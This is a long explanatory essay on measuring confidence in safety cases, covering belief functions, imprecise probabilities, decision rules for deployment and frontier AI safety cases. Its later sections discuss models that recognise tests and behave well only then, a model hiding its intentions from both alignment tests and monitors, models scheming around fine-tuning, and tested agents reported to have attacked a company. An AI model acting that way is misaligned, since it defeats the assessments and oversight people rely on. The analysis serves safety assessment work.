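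Herd and colleagues also vary the opinion about an assumption behind the top goal, and find that less confidence in the assumption makes the result lower and less certain. One of their three cases is labelled "full uncertainty" but uses a disbelief of 1, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of ignorance about the assumption. They acknowledge that their operators need independent evidence, which real cases often lack, for example when several metrics come from the same dataset. Subjective logic has an averaging fusion operator for dependent opinions, but analysts can only choose it for that reason if they notice the dependence.

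### Weighing evidence and checking logic

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that theories of this kind are plausible for judging how evidence bears on a claim. The traffic signal is a fair example, since a noisy sensor may support "red or yellow" without supporting either colour. They object to using the same theories in the higher levels of the argument, which consist of logical steps. Their own method keeps defeaters, logic and confidence in separate stages. They think that belief-function methods are meant to deal with all three at once, and so represent the logic poorly. They also take the number of competing combination rules as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. In an earlier report, they described soundness as a yes-or-no judgement based on interpreting the argument as a proof.

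Their objection is strongest when premises conflict. If a test shows that the software breaks a requirement, a method that accepts disbelief lowers confidence in the top claim, and the assessment continues. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead stop and repair the software or the case. Averaging or normalising a known fault into a slightly lower number hides a critical fact about the system.

Defenders can answer that the mathematics doesn't require them to skip the earlier checks. In the rule-based method of Idmessaoud and colleagues, a deductive step is one whose rule has a mass of 1. The belief in a claim is then the product of the beliefs in its premises, a formula that Bloomfield and Rushby have used themselves. Belief functions add a record of how much the assessors have left uncommitted, which a sound argument needs as much as an unsound one. Doubt can also return after the logical check.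 For example, the runtime indicators may reveal a few violations, too weak as evidence to refute a claim but too many to ignore.

Uncommitted mass also has an advantage when the justification for a step is in doubt. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) label each claim true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. If the justification for a step is false or uncertain, the claim that step supports is uncertain, whether its premises are true, false or uncertain. They treat a premise as true or false only when the evidence is consistent and unambiguous and comes from trusted sources and sound methods, or when someone can control the premise as an assumption. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

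They also give a probabilistic version of their rule, but warn against using it. If the premises hold with probability 0.9 and the justification with probability 0.8, the claim gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82, because they assign the claim a probability of 0.5 when the justification fails. They worry that such a figure looks more precise than the knowledge behind it can support. A belief function keeps the 0.72 separate from the 0.2 and gives the interval 0.72 to 0.92, as in the earlier conversion of a verdict of 0.9 held with confidence 0.8. The interval is centred on 0.82, and its width is the weight given to the assumed 0.5. An assessor could get the same interval from a credal set, without choosing between Dempster's rule and its alternatives.

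## Deciding whether to accept a system when confidence is an interval

Whether a given level of confidence is high enough depends on what people stand to gain or lose. Suppose that deploying the shutdown system gains 1 unit if it is safe enough and loses 10 if it isn't, while holding it back gains and loses nothing. The precise Bayesian rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its gains and losses weighted by their probabilities. If p is the confidence that the system is safe enough, the expected utility of deployment is

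p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10 = 11p − 10

This is positive when p is above 10/11, or about 0.909. An assessor with a confidence of 0.95 therefore deploys the system, and one with 0.90 holds it back.

If the confidence is an interval from 0.90 to 0.99, the expected utility of deployment runs from −0.10 to 0.89, so deployment is the better option under some distributions in the credal set but not others. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares three decision rules for this situation: maximin, maximality and E-admissibility. The rules can differ only when the best option depends on the distribution, because all three exclude an option if another has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. All three would therefore lead to deployment if the interval were 0.92 to 0.99.

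### When the distributions disagree

The simplest approach is to use the midpoint of the interval. Here the midpoint is 0.945, which gives deployment an expected utility of 0.395, so the assessors deploy. For a single decision, this gives the same answer as a uniform second-order distribution over the interval.

Maximin judges each option by its lowest expected utility. That is −0.10 for deployment and 0 for holding back, so the assessors hold back. Maximax uses the highest expected utility instead, and they deploy. The Hurwicz rule mixes the two, with a weight w on the worst case and 1 − w on the best:

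−0.10 × w + 0.89 × (1 − w) = 0.89 − 0.99w

The assessors therefore deploy if w is below about 0.90. The rule expresses caution as an explicit number, w, which someone still has to choose.

E-admissibility, the rule associated with Levi, permits every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Deployment is best at 0.95 and holding back is best at 0.90, so both are permitted. The assessors then need another reason to choose between them, and Levi allows further conditions based on the assessors' values.

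Defenders of maximin often cite a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution explains both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. Maximin explains both, because the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a rival explanation, that people offered a bet suspect that the other side has an advantage. A regulator has a similar reason for caution when the developer has chosen which evidence to submit.

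### More than two options

Maximality keeps an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Troffaes (2018) points out in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* that maximality always agrees with E-admissibility when there are only two options. The two criteria can disagree once there is a third.

Suppose the operator could run a pilot at a quarter of the scale, with a fixed cost of 0.01. Its expected utility is a quarter of that of full deployment, minus 0.01, so it ranges from −0.035 to about 0.21. The pilot is never the best option, because full deployment is better when its expected utility is positive and holding back is better otherwise. E-admissibility therefore excludes the pilot. Maximality keeps it, because the pilot is better than full deployment at 0.90 and better than holding back at 0.99.

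Troffaes gives an argument against keeping such an option. The operator could instead deploy fully with probability one quarter and otherwise hold back. This lottery is better than the pilot by 0.01 under every distribution. But few regulators would accept a lottery, and the calculation leaves out the main reason for running a pilot, which is to learn from it.

A still weaker rule, interval dominance, excludes an option only if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative. Suppose a rushed deployment would gain 1.01 if the system is safe and lose 12 if it isn't. As confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its expected utility rises from about −0.29 to 0.88, but is always lower than that of ordinary deployment. Interval dominance still does not exclude the rushed deployment, because the two options' ranges of expected utility overlap.

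| Rule | Deploy or hold back | With the pilot and the rushed deployment added |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Deploy | Deploy |
| Maximin | Hold back | Hold back |
| Maximax | Deploy | Deploy |
| E-admissibility | Either | Deploy or hold back |
| Maximality | Either | Deploy, hold back or pilot |
| Interval dominance | Either | Any of the four |

The last three rules permit fewer options as the credal set shrinks, so the number of options left shows whether the evidence is strong enough to settle the decision. Maximin usually selects one option even if the assessors know nothing, so a reader who sees only the decision can't tell whether it was based on strong evidence or none. Troffaes recommends choosing a rule according to the decision-maker's goals. He also suggests using interval dominance as a quick first filter when there are many options, because it needs only two calculations per option.

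### A threshold on the lower probability

A regulator who approves a system only when its lower probability of being safe reaches a threshold is using maximin, provided rejection has a fixed value of zero. If approval gains G when the system is safe and loses L when it isn't, the threshold is L/(G + L). A regulator who demands a lower probability of 0.99 is therefore acting as if the loss were 99 times the gain.

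Salako and Muhammad treat conservative Bayesian inference as maximin. The utility of accepting software is its unknown chance of handling the next m demands correctly, and the utility of rejecting it is a constant, the smallest such chance the assessor would accept. This version has no separate term for costs, so the assessor has to allow for them when setting the constant.

The value of rejecting a system often isn't fixed. If the plant would keep using an old shutdown system, rejecting the new one also carries risks. Suppose the expected utility of keeping the old system is between −0.50 and 0.20. Under maximin, the new system is now the better choice, because its worst case is −0.10 rather than −0.50. A regulator who still required a lower probability of at least 0.909 would reject the new system and leave the plant with the old one, which has the lower worst-case expected utility.

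A regulator who sets a threshold on the lower probability also rejects many safe systems. Suppose the regulator receives 100 systems, each with an interval of 0.90 to 0.99, and rejects them all. If the intervals are right on average, between 90 and 99 of the systems are safe. Count 10 units for each unsafe system avoided and 1 unit for each safe system given up. If 90 are safe, rejecting them all has a net benefit of 100 − 90 = 10 units. If 99 are safe, it has a net loss of 99 − 10 = 89 units. A regulator who wanted to minimise the largest possible shortfall from the best decision, a rule called minimax regret, would approve all 100.

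The main defence of the threshold is that it gives developers a reason to narrow the interval, which they can often do. This works well if gathering better evidence is feasible. But if no practical amount of testing could resolve the remaining doubt, the regulator would reject safe systems without getting any more evidence in return.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that no rule of this kind can be satisfactory. In Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, he argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. He grants that two rational people might hold different probabilities on the same evidence, as long as each has a precise one. His argument uses two bets on some claim H:

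| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

Someone offers you bet A and then, immediately after you decide, bet B. You know this in advance, your opinion about H doesn't change in between, and you care only about money. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person will accept at least one of the bets, because accepting both guarantees $5 more than accepting neither.

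His second premise is that people with precise probabilities always meet this requirement. If p is the probability of H, the expected value is 15 − 25p for bet A and 25p − 10 for bet B. Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and bet B if p is above 0.4, so at least one of them is worth taking whatever the value of p.

The third premise is that no acceptable decision rule guarantees the same result for people with imprecise probabilities. Suppose your interval for H is 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected value then ranges from −5 to 12.5, and bet B's from −7.5 to 10. A permissive rule such as E-admissibility lets you accept or reject each bet when you consider it separately, so it allows you to reject both.

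This pattern could occur in a safety programme whose managers are unsure whether the shutdown system's requirements are complete. They first consider a backup system, which would gain 15 if the requirements are incomplete and lose 10 if they are complete. They then consider ending some manual inspections, which would gain 15 if the requirements are complete and lose 10 if they aren't. If the gains and losses can simply be added, doing both is 5 better than doing neither, whether or not the requirements are complete. But managers who treat each proposal as optional may turn down both.

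The midpoint rule avoids this but, in Elga's view, removes the point of having an interval. If the interval for H is 0.1 to 0.8, the rule values a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 0.45, it is strange for it to support a price of exactly $45.

Elga then considers three ways to connect the two choices. The first is to narrow the interval after each choice, so that someone who rejects bet A must give H a probability of at least 0.6. He objects that choices are not evidence, whereas on this proposal putting on a raincoat would make you more confident that it will rain.

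The second proposal is to require people who reject bet A to form a plan to accept bet B, and the third is to judge the sequence of choices as well as each choice separately. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and is offered bet B in two situations, one in which she has already rejected bet A and one in which she was never offered bet A. Her beliefs and the consequences of accepting or rejecting bet B are the same in both situations. He concludes that the same rational requirements must apply to her in both, whatever she planned or did earlier. After rejecting these proposals, Elga infers that rational people must have precise probabilities.

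### Replies to Elga

Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that maximin escapes the argument if you look ahead. He credits the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld with pressing closely related points, and Sahlin and Weirich reached the same explanation independently in *Unsharp sharpness*. Suppose you know that you will use maximin for both choices. If you accept bet A, you will then accept bet B, because the two together guarantee $5. If you reject bet A, you will also reject bet B, because its worst expected value is −$7.50. Your first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so you accept both bets. Someone who applied maximin to each bet without looking ahead would reject both.

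Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, questions the main premise. Accepting both bets is better than accepting neither, but you never choose between those two options. You decide only on bet A at the first stage and only on bet B at the second. So the usual principle that you should never choose an option certain to be worse than an available alternative doesn't apply.

Chandler also proves that maximin satisfies a slightly weaker premise, which covers only people who also know their own beliefs, remember their first choice and expect to choose rationally later. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance do not satisfy even this premise. For example, suppose your credal set has only two members, one giving H probability 1 and the other giving it probability 0, and you think you are equally likely to accept or reject bet B whatever you do first. Under the first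 member, rejecting bet A has an expected value of 7.5 and accepting it −2.5. Under the second, rejecting bet B is better than accepting it. These three rules therefore permit you to reject both bets. The argument is thus a stronger objection to some rules for imprecise probabilities than to others.

Others reply that people may reject both bets without being irrational. Levi thought that people could use one permissible distribution for the first choice and another for the second. According to Elga, Seidenfeld once said that people who won't bet on either side of a question at 1 to 2 may still be rational, even if they are cowards. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They add that his argument would also show that no two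 goods are ever incomparable, which seems to prove too much. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, thinks Elga's argument fails if an imprecise probability is a kind of vagueness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, and holds that imprecise probabilities could be a good model of belief even without a good decision rule. This reply is little help to a regulator, who has to make a decision. The look-ahead reply is more useful. Managers should consider the backup system and the inspections together, or at least work out what they will do about the inspections before they decide on the backup system. This is harder when different departments make the two decisions.

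Maximin's own difficulty is that it can require people to pay to avoid relevant information, as Elga notes in the errata. Suppose assessors have a precise confidence of 0.95, so deployment is worth 0.45 to them. If reading a free review would dilate their confidence to an interval of 0 to 1, they would then not deploy, whatever the review concluded, so they would pay up to 0.45 to avoid reading it. They could instead plan to ignore the review, but Elga would ask what reason they have to keep to that plan once the interval has widened.

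### Which evidence to buy

In the precise treatment, the value of information is the increase in expected utility from making the decision after seeing the evidence. Consider a test that a safe system passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If the operator deploys after a pass and holds back after a failure, the expected utility is

0.95 × p × 1 − 0.20 × (1 − p) × 10 = 2.95p − 2

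At a confidence of 0.945 this is about 0.79, compared with 0.395 for deploying without the test. The test is therefore worth about 0.39. With the interval, its value depends on where in the range the confidence is:

| Confidence before the test | Best option without the test | With the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| 0.945 | 0.395 | 0.788 | 0.393 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.921 | 0.031 |

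The test's value peaks at about 0.68 when confidence is 0.909, where the decision is closest. If the test costs 0.5, an assessor who uses the midpoint of the interval will deploy immediately without buying it. A regulator who uses maximin would buy it, because it raises the worst expected utility from 0 to 0.155 after subtracting its cost.

The test also leads to the same decision under every distribution in the credal set. After a pass, confidence is between about 0.977 and 0.998, so deploying is the better choice under all of them. After a failure, it is between 0.36 and 0.86, so not deploying is better under all of them.

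An interval can also show which part of the argument to investigate. Suppose the top claim rests on three subclaims, the sideclaim is certain, and nobody knows how the subclaims depend on one another. The lower probability of the top claim is then one minus the sum of the doubts, and the threshold for deployment is still 0.909. The last column shows the best that further work on each subclaim could achieve if it raised the lower end of that interval to the upper end:

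| Subclaim | Interval | Lower probability of the top claim now | Best result from narrowing this interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the requirements are complete | 0.940 to 0.945 | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| B, the software meets them | 0.965 to 0.990 | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| C, plant conditions are as assumed | 0.995 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.905 |

Work on B is the only work that can change the decision by itself. A contributes the most doubt, but the assessors have already studied it closely and have little room to raise its lower probability. If the developers want higher confidence in A, they may have to change the requirements instead of studying them further. For B, they need to raise the lower probability from 0.965 to about 0.974, which gives them a target when planning more tests.

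Narrowing the interval for B could also show that 0.965 was about right, and the developers would have paid for the work only for the system to still fail the standard. The interval doesn't show how likely this is. A precise Bayesian assigns a probability to each possible result, and so can compare the expected benefit of the work with its cost. But those probabilities are also judgements, often based on less evidence than the original intervals. A reasonable compromise is to use the intervals to discard work that cannot change the decision, then estimate the value of the remaining work under several distributions.

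A regulator using a permissive rule should also look for evidence that could lower the upper probability. If a countercase reduced the top claim's upper probability from 0.99 to below 0.909, holding the system back would be the better choice under every distribution, and there would be no need to spend anything on B.

### Higher stakes and wider sets

So far, the threshold has depended only on the ratio of loss to gain. If an operator installs the same software at 100 plants, with a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't, the threshold is still 0.909. The philosophers Brian Hill and Richard Bradley have each developed an approach in which the size of the stakes matters too. Assessors state several credal sets, one inside another. They are more confident in the wider sets, because these rule out less. The decision-maker can rely on a narrow set when little is at stake, but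 needs a wider one when the stakes are higher.

Suppose the assessors are moderately confident that the probability that the system is safe lies between 0.93 and 0.97, and highly confident that it lies between 0.90 and 0.99. For one plant, the regulator might accept moderate confidence. The worst expected utility of deployment is then 11 × 0.93 − 10 = 0.23, so maximin permits it. For 100 plants, the regulator might require high confidence. The worst expected utility is then 100 × (11 × 0.90 − 10) = −10, so the regulator refuses.

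Nested sets resemble Gärdenfors and Sahlin's proposal to consider only sufficiently reliable distributions, but the cut-off depends on the stakes. They also help with the arbitrary endpoints of a single interval, since an expert who hesitates between "0.93 to 0.97" and "0.90 to 0.99" can state both and say how confident they are in each. However, somebody has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires, and this choice can determine the result.

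A precise Bayesian can also be more cautious about 100 plants, by treating a loss of 1,000 as more than 100 times as bad as a loss of 10. That extra caution would apply equally to well-understood risks, such as a failure rate known from decades of records. With nested sets, it applies only where the evidence is weak, because the sets are all nearly the same when the evidence is strong.

Whoever defines the decision can influence the stakes. An operator with 100 plants could apply for approval one plant at a time, so that each application needed only moderate confidence and all 100 eventually passed. But all the plants would run the same software, so if it were unsafe, every approval would be wrong. A regulator who uses nested sets should therefore base the stakes on the total number of plants that may eventually use the software.

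## Confidence in safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their developers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Safety cases in those industries usually concern a machine with a fixed function, whereas a frontier model has many possible uses, and much of the danger comes from what other people might do with it.

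In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, published in February 2025, Steve Barrett and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's methods to a safety case whose top claim is that deploying the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They adapted the case from a template by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which is an inability argument. In an inability argument, a system is considered safe because it isn't capable of the harm. In a control argument, the system could do harm, but safeguards are expected to prevent it. Barrett and colleagues thought that inability arguments might be enough for the models of the time, but expected more capable models to need control arguments.

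The top claim is that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Developers can test the first part, but the second relies on monitoring after release because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. In Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical version, the developer takes the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, and no such attack does more than $1 billion of damage in that time.

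### Seven days to take a system offline

The seven-day limit depends on three steps. Barrett and colleagues assumed the following confidences for illustration:

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
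| The system goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

For the last step, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and the sideclaim is that the test represents real conditions. A defeater is that executives might ignore the protocol under pressure to keep the system running.

Multiplying the three results gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218. The doubts (0.52, 0.19 and 0.44) add up to 1.15, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a lower bound of 0. If we treat the three results as separate probabilities with unknown dependence, the probability that all three subclaims are true is between 0 and 0.48.

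Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example in December 2025 and pointed out that the subclaims are already conditional. The five days for revising the safety case start when the developer detects the attack, and the one day for removal starts when the top claim becomes false. Each confidence assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so by the chain rule the product is exactly the probability that all three succeed. Barrett and colleagues also assign a confidence of 0.8 to the sideclaim that the steps follow one another without delay, which lowers the result to 0.17.

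On this reading, an interval from 0 to 0.48 shrinks to a single number without any new evidence. That is legitimate only if the assessors had the conditional question in mind. "Within five days of detection" covers attacks that took three weeks to detect as well as those detected in a day. If quickly detected attacks are easier to analyse, 0.81 is too low for them. It would be safer to ask the assessors, "If monitoring detects the attack within a day, how likely is it that the revision takes no more than five days?"

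The developer could also meet the seven-day limit if one of the steps fails. If detection takes two days, revision three and removal one, the system is offline after six days, even though the subclaim about detection is false. The figure of 0.17 is therefore a lower limit on confidence that the developer will act in time.

Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95%. Their calculation has seven inputs, the six in the table and the sideclaim about delay. If all seven are equal, each must be 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927 for the product method and 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929 for the sum of doubts, or about 99.3% either way. They doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in judgements about future events, and the calculation covers only a small part of the whole case.

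Earlier methods give an idea of how much evidence 99.3% would take. Under Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, a lower probability of 0.993 that monitoring will catch the next novel attack within a day requires 284 successes and no failures. There may never be that many novel kinds of attack to learn from. The actual subclaim is stricter, because it covers every novel attack, not just the next one.

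### Putting ranges on the inputs

Barrett and colleagues give no ranges for these seven inputs. Suppose we add the same margin to each:

| Margin on each input | Product | Dependence unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0 to 0.60 |
| ±0.05 | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0 to 0.65 |
| ±0.10 | 0.07 to 0.41 | 0 to 0.70 |

With no margin, the upper limit is 0.60 instead of 0.48 because the dependence between each piece of evidence and its sideclaim is now unknown too.

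At high confidence, dependence between the inputs matters much less than the width of their intervals. When each input is between 0.98 and 0.998, the overall confidence is between 0.87 and 0.99 assuming independence, and between 0.86 and 0.998 with unknown dependence. A target of 95% falls well inside both ranges, so establishing independence would not settle whether the case meets it.

Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that such numbers are more useful for comparing options than as absolute measures of confidence. In their example, refuting a doubt about detection raises that input from 0.60 to 0.85 and the overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting a doubt about the shutdown protocol raises its input from 0.80 to 0.90 and the overall confidence only to 0.20. Under the product method, the gain from refuting the detection doubt is about 3.3 times the gain from refuting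 the shutdown doubt whatever values the remaining five inputs have, so the two options can be compared without knowing those values.

Their formula for deciding which defeater to investigate first is less reliable. It adds the probability that the defeater is right to the gain from refuting it, then divides by the effort. The detection defeater scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38, and the shutdown defeater scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The probabilities are much larger than the gains, so the detection defeater would score 1.25 even if there were no gain from refuting it. The paper recommends testing how sensitive the scores are to the weights.

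### Language models as the experts

Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they ran a Delphi process with language models. They used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave them 40 professional roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the copies' probability estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that favoured copies whose answers had changed least between rounds. This weighting rewards consistency rather than accuracy, so it also favours a copy that sticks to a bad answer.

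They tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions dated from after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel's probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than those of the human forecasters, even though the humans had the advantage of sometimes using information from more than six months later. The panel was more likely to be wrong when the copies disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

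A panel can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated. The questions also covered general events, and many of the largest disagreements with Metaculus concerned political or organisational developments. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the panel can judge doubts about a cyber safety case.

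The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the template was right. Seven estimates were between 62% and 73%, including 71% for "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" and 67% for developers having incentives not to shut a system down. The eighth was 19%, for models scheming to get around fine-tuning. Across ten runs, the standard deviations were 4 to 7 percentage points.

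Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage because a third party can repeat the procedure and get a similar answer. But it measures only how much the answer changes when the same model repeats the exercise. All 50 copies were trained on the same data, so they can make the same mistake, and averaging their answers will reproduce it every time.

If we don't know how the eight defeaters depend on each other, the probability that none of them is right is between 0 and 0.27. The upper limit is 0.27 because the most probable defeater has a 73% chance of being right. If we lower and raise every estimate by one standard deviation to account for the spread in the estimates, the range becomes 0 to 0.31. The authors expect developers to fix most of these problems in a finished case, so this result applies only to the template as it stands.

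For the Metaculus questions, they also drew 95% intervals by treating each estimate as if it were based on ten observations. An estimate of 70% then has an interval of roughly 40% to 90%, far wider than the spread between runs. But they chose the number ten themselves, and a hundred observations would give a much narrower interval.

### Why the intervals stay wide

One reason is the lack of an operating record. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that ordinary cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics, while AI catastrophes have no history of repeated events. As with autonomous vehicles, an old model's record helps only as far as assessors trust that the new model is no worse. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI's view that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of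 "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

Tests may also fail to represent deployment. OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested, since a model that does may behave differently in real use. Suppose assessors think there is a 5% probability that the system is dangerous but recognises every test and behaves well in it. No number of passed tests can reduce that 5%, because such a system would pass them all. The assessors would need different evidence, such as tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

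In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for frontier AI rely too heavily on tests at the time of deployment. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as those for bird strikes are only one part of the argument for its safety. They say frontier AI safety cases tend to present a system as safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. They would add evidence from the system's whole life, including how the developer chose the training methods and how it monitors the system after release.

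Such evidence could support the claim independently of the tests. But it would narrow the interval only if assessors knew how training decisions affect a model's later behaviour, which engineers understand much less well than how design decisions affect an engine. Assessors would therefore start with wide intervals for some of this evidence too.

The hardest judgements concern future misuse. The claim that a novel attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in a week relies on past attacks, none of which used the new system. Barrett and colleagues describe a further problem with the monitoring. If it might miss a novel attack, the developer must assess how likely and how severe the attack would be before accepting the residual risk. But the argument relied on monitoring because nobody could foresee the attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that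 the case depends less on predicting each threat.

### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that ignorance matters more than chance for the risk of AI catastrophes, and that analysts should report belief and plausibility as well as probability. The probability of such a catastrophe is called "p(doom)" in slang. His brief is about AI catastrophes in general, not safety cases.

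His main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. Someone who reports only 1/3 leaves out that half the die is unknown.

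Lohn would describe an expert's opinion with the same three numbers as subjective logic: belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which he calls ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He gets a probability by dividing belief by the sum of belief and disbelief.

He applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. Both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would have a certainty of 0.4995 against it, while the worried group would have only 0.0015 and assign almost everything else to ignorance. The groups would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe.

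This result depends heavily on how Lohn converts the three numbers into a probability. Under subjective logic with a base rate of 0.5, half of the ignorance would count towards catastrophe, and the same opinions would give probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25, a twofold difference instead of a 250-fold one. Lohn says that these opinions are only mathematically possible, and that an analyst would have to ask the groups what they meant.

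He also combines two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe:

| How the analyst treats the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remaining 85% and 80% are certainty that it won't happen | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The same | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
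| The same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Each is 30% reliable, and both judged the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Logarithmic pooling is a kind of average for experts who do not have separate evidence. The belief varies about tenfold across the table, mostly because the analyst can make different assumptions about what the experts meant by 15% and 20%.

The figure of 0.042 also depends on the unstated assumption that both experts started at even odds and then lowered their estimates, which is why it is lower than either expert's own figure. If both had started at 10% and then found separate evidence that raised their estimates, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of about 0.28.

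Lohn concedes that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility because they have had less practice with them. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

These questions would be useful at each leaf of a safety case. For example, the language model panel gave a 71% probability that cyber risks would outpace monitoring. If an analyst judged the panel to be 30% reliable, as in Lohn's example, 0.21 would count for the defeater and 0.09 against it, giving an interval of 0.21 to 0.91. The 30% would also need justification, but a reviewer could see and challenge it.

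### What developers have said

According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has developed templates and outline arguments. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines on how developers should assess confidence in a safety case. They noted that someone still had to decide how much confidence was enough, and that even 95% might be far too low for the most serious harms.

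OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training in September 2026, after agents it was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and said it was working on a framework, according to The Indian Express. The guidelines covered reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, but not deployment. In another post that month, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company said international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

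By November OpenAI had gone further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it lists safety cases among the processes it has introduced and says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. The company relies on several layers of protection, including isolated test environments and monitoring, so that if one fails, others can help. This approach is much closer to a control argument than to the inability argument of 2025.

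These OpenAI statements do not appear to give an interval, or even a single figure, for confidence in a safety case, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge how much the layers add. If three layers each have a 5% chance of failing when needed, the chance that all three fail is 0.0125% if they fail independently, but it could be as high as 5% if their dependence is unknown. Dependence is a concern because a model that hides its intentions could pass the alignment tests and also give the monitors nothing to detect.

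OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), these limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. Such a rule would need to specify how confidence is measured. If new research widened the probability interval for a safety claim from 0.60–0.80 to 0.60–0.95, the midpoint would rise from 0.70 to 0.775, but the lower probability would stay at 0.60. A regulator might then relax the limits if it used the midpoint, but would have no reason to if it used the lower probability.

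## Criticisms and tests of numerical confidence methods

A rule that relaxes safety limits as confidence grows needs a reliable method for measuring confidence. In their 2016 report for NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or closely related methods, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their method with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway thought such examples were weak evidence for a method, but that a single implausible answer could cast real doubt on it.

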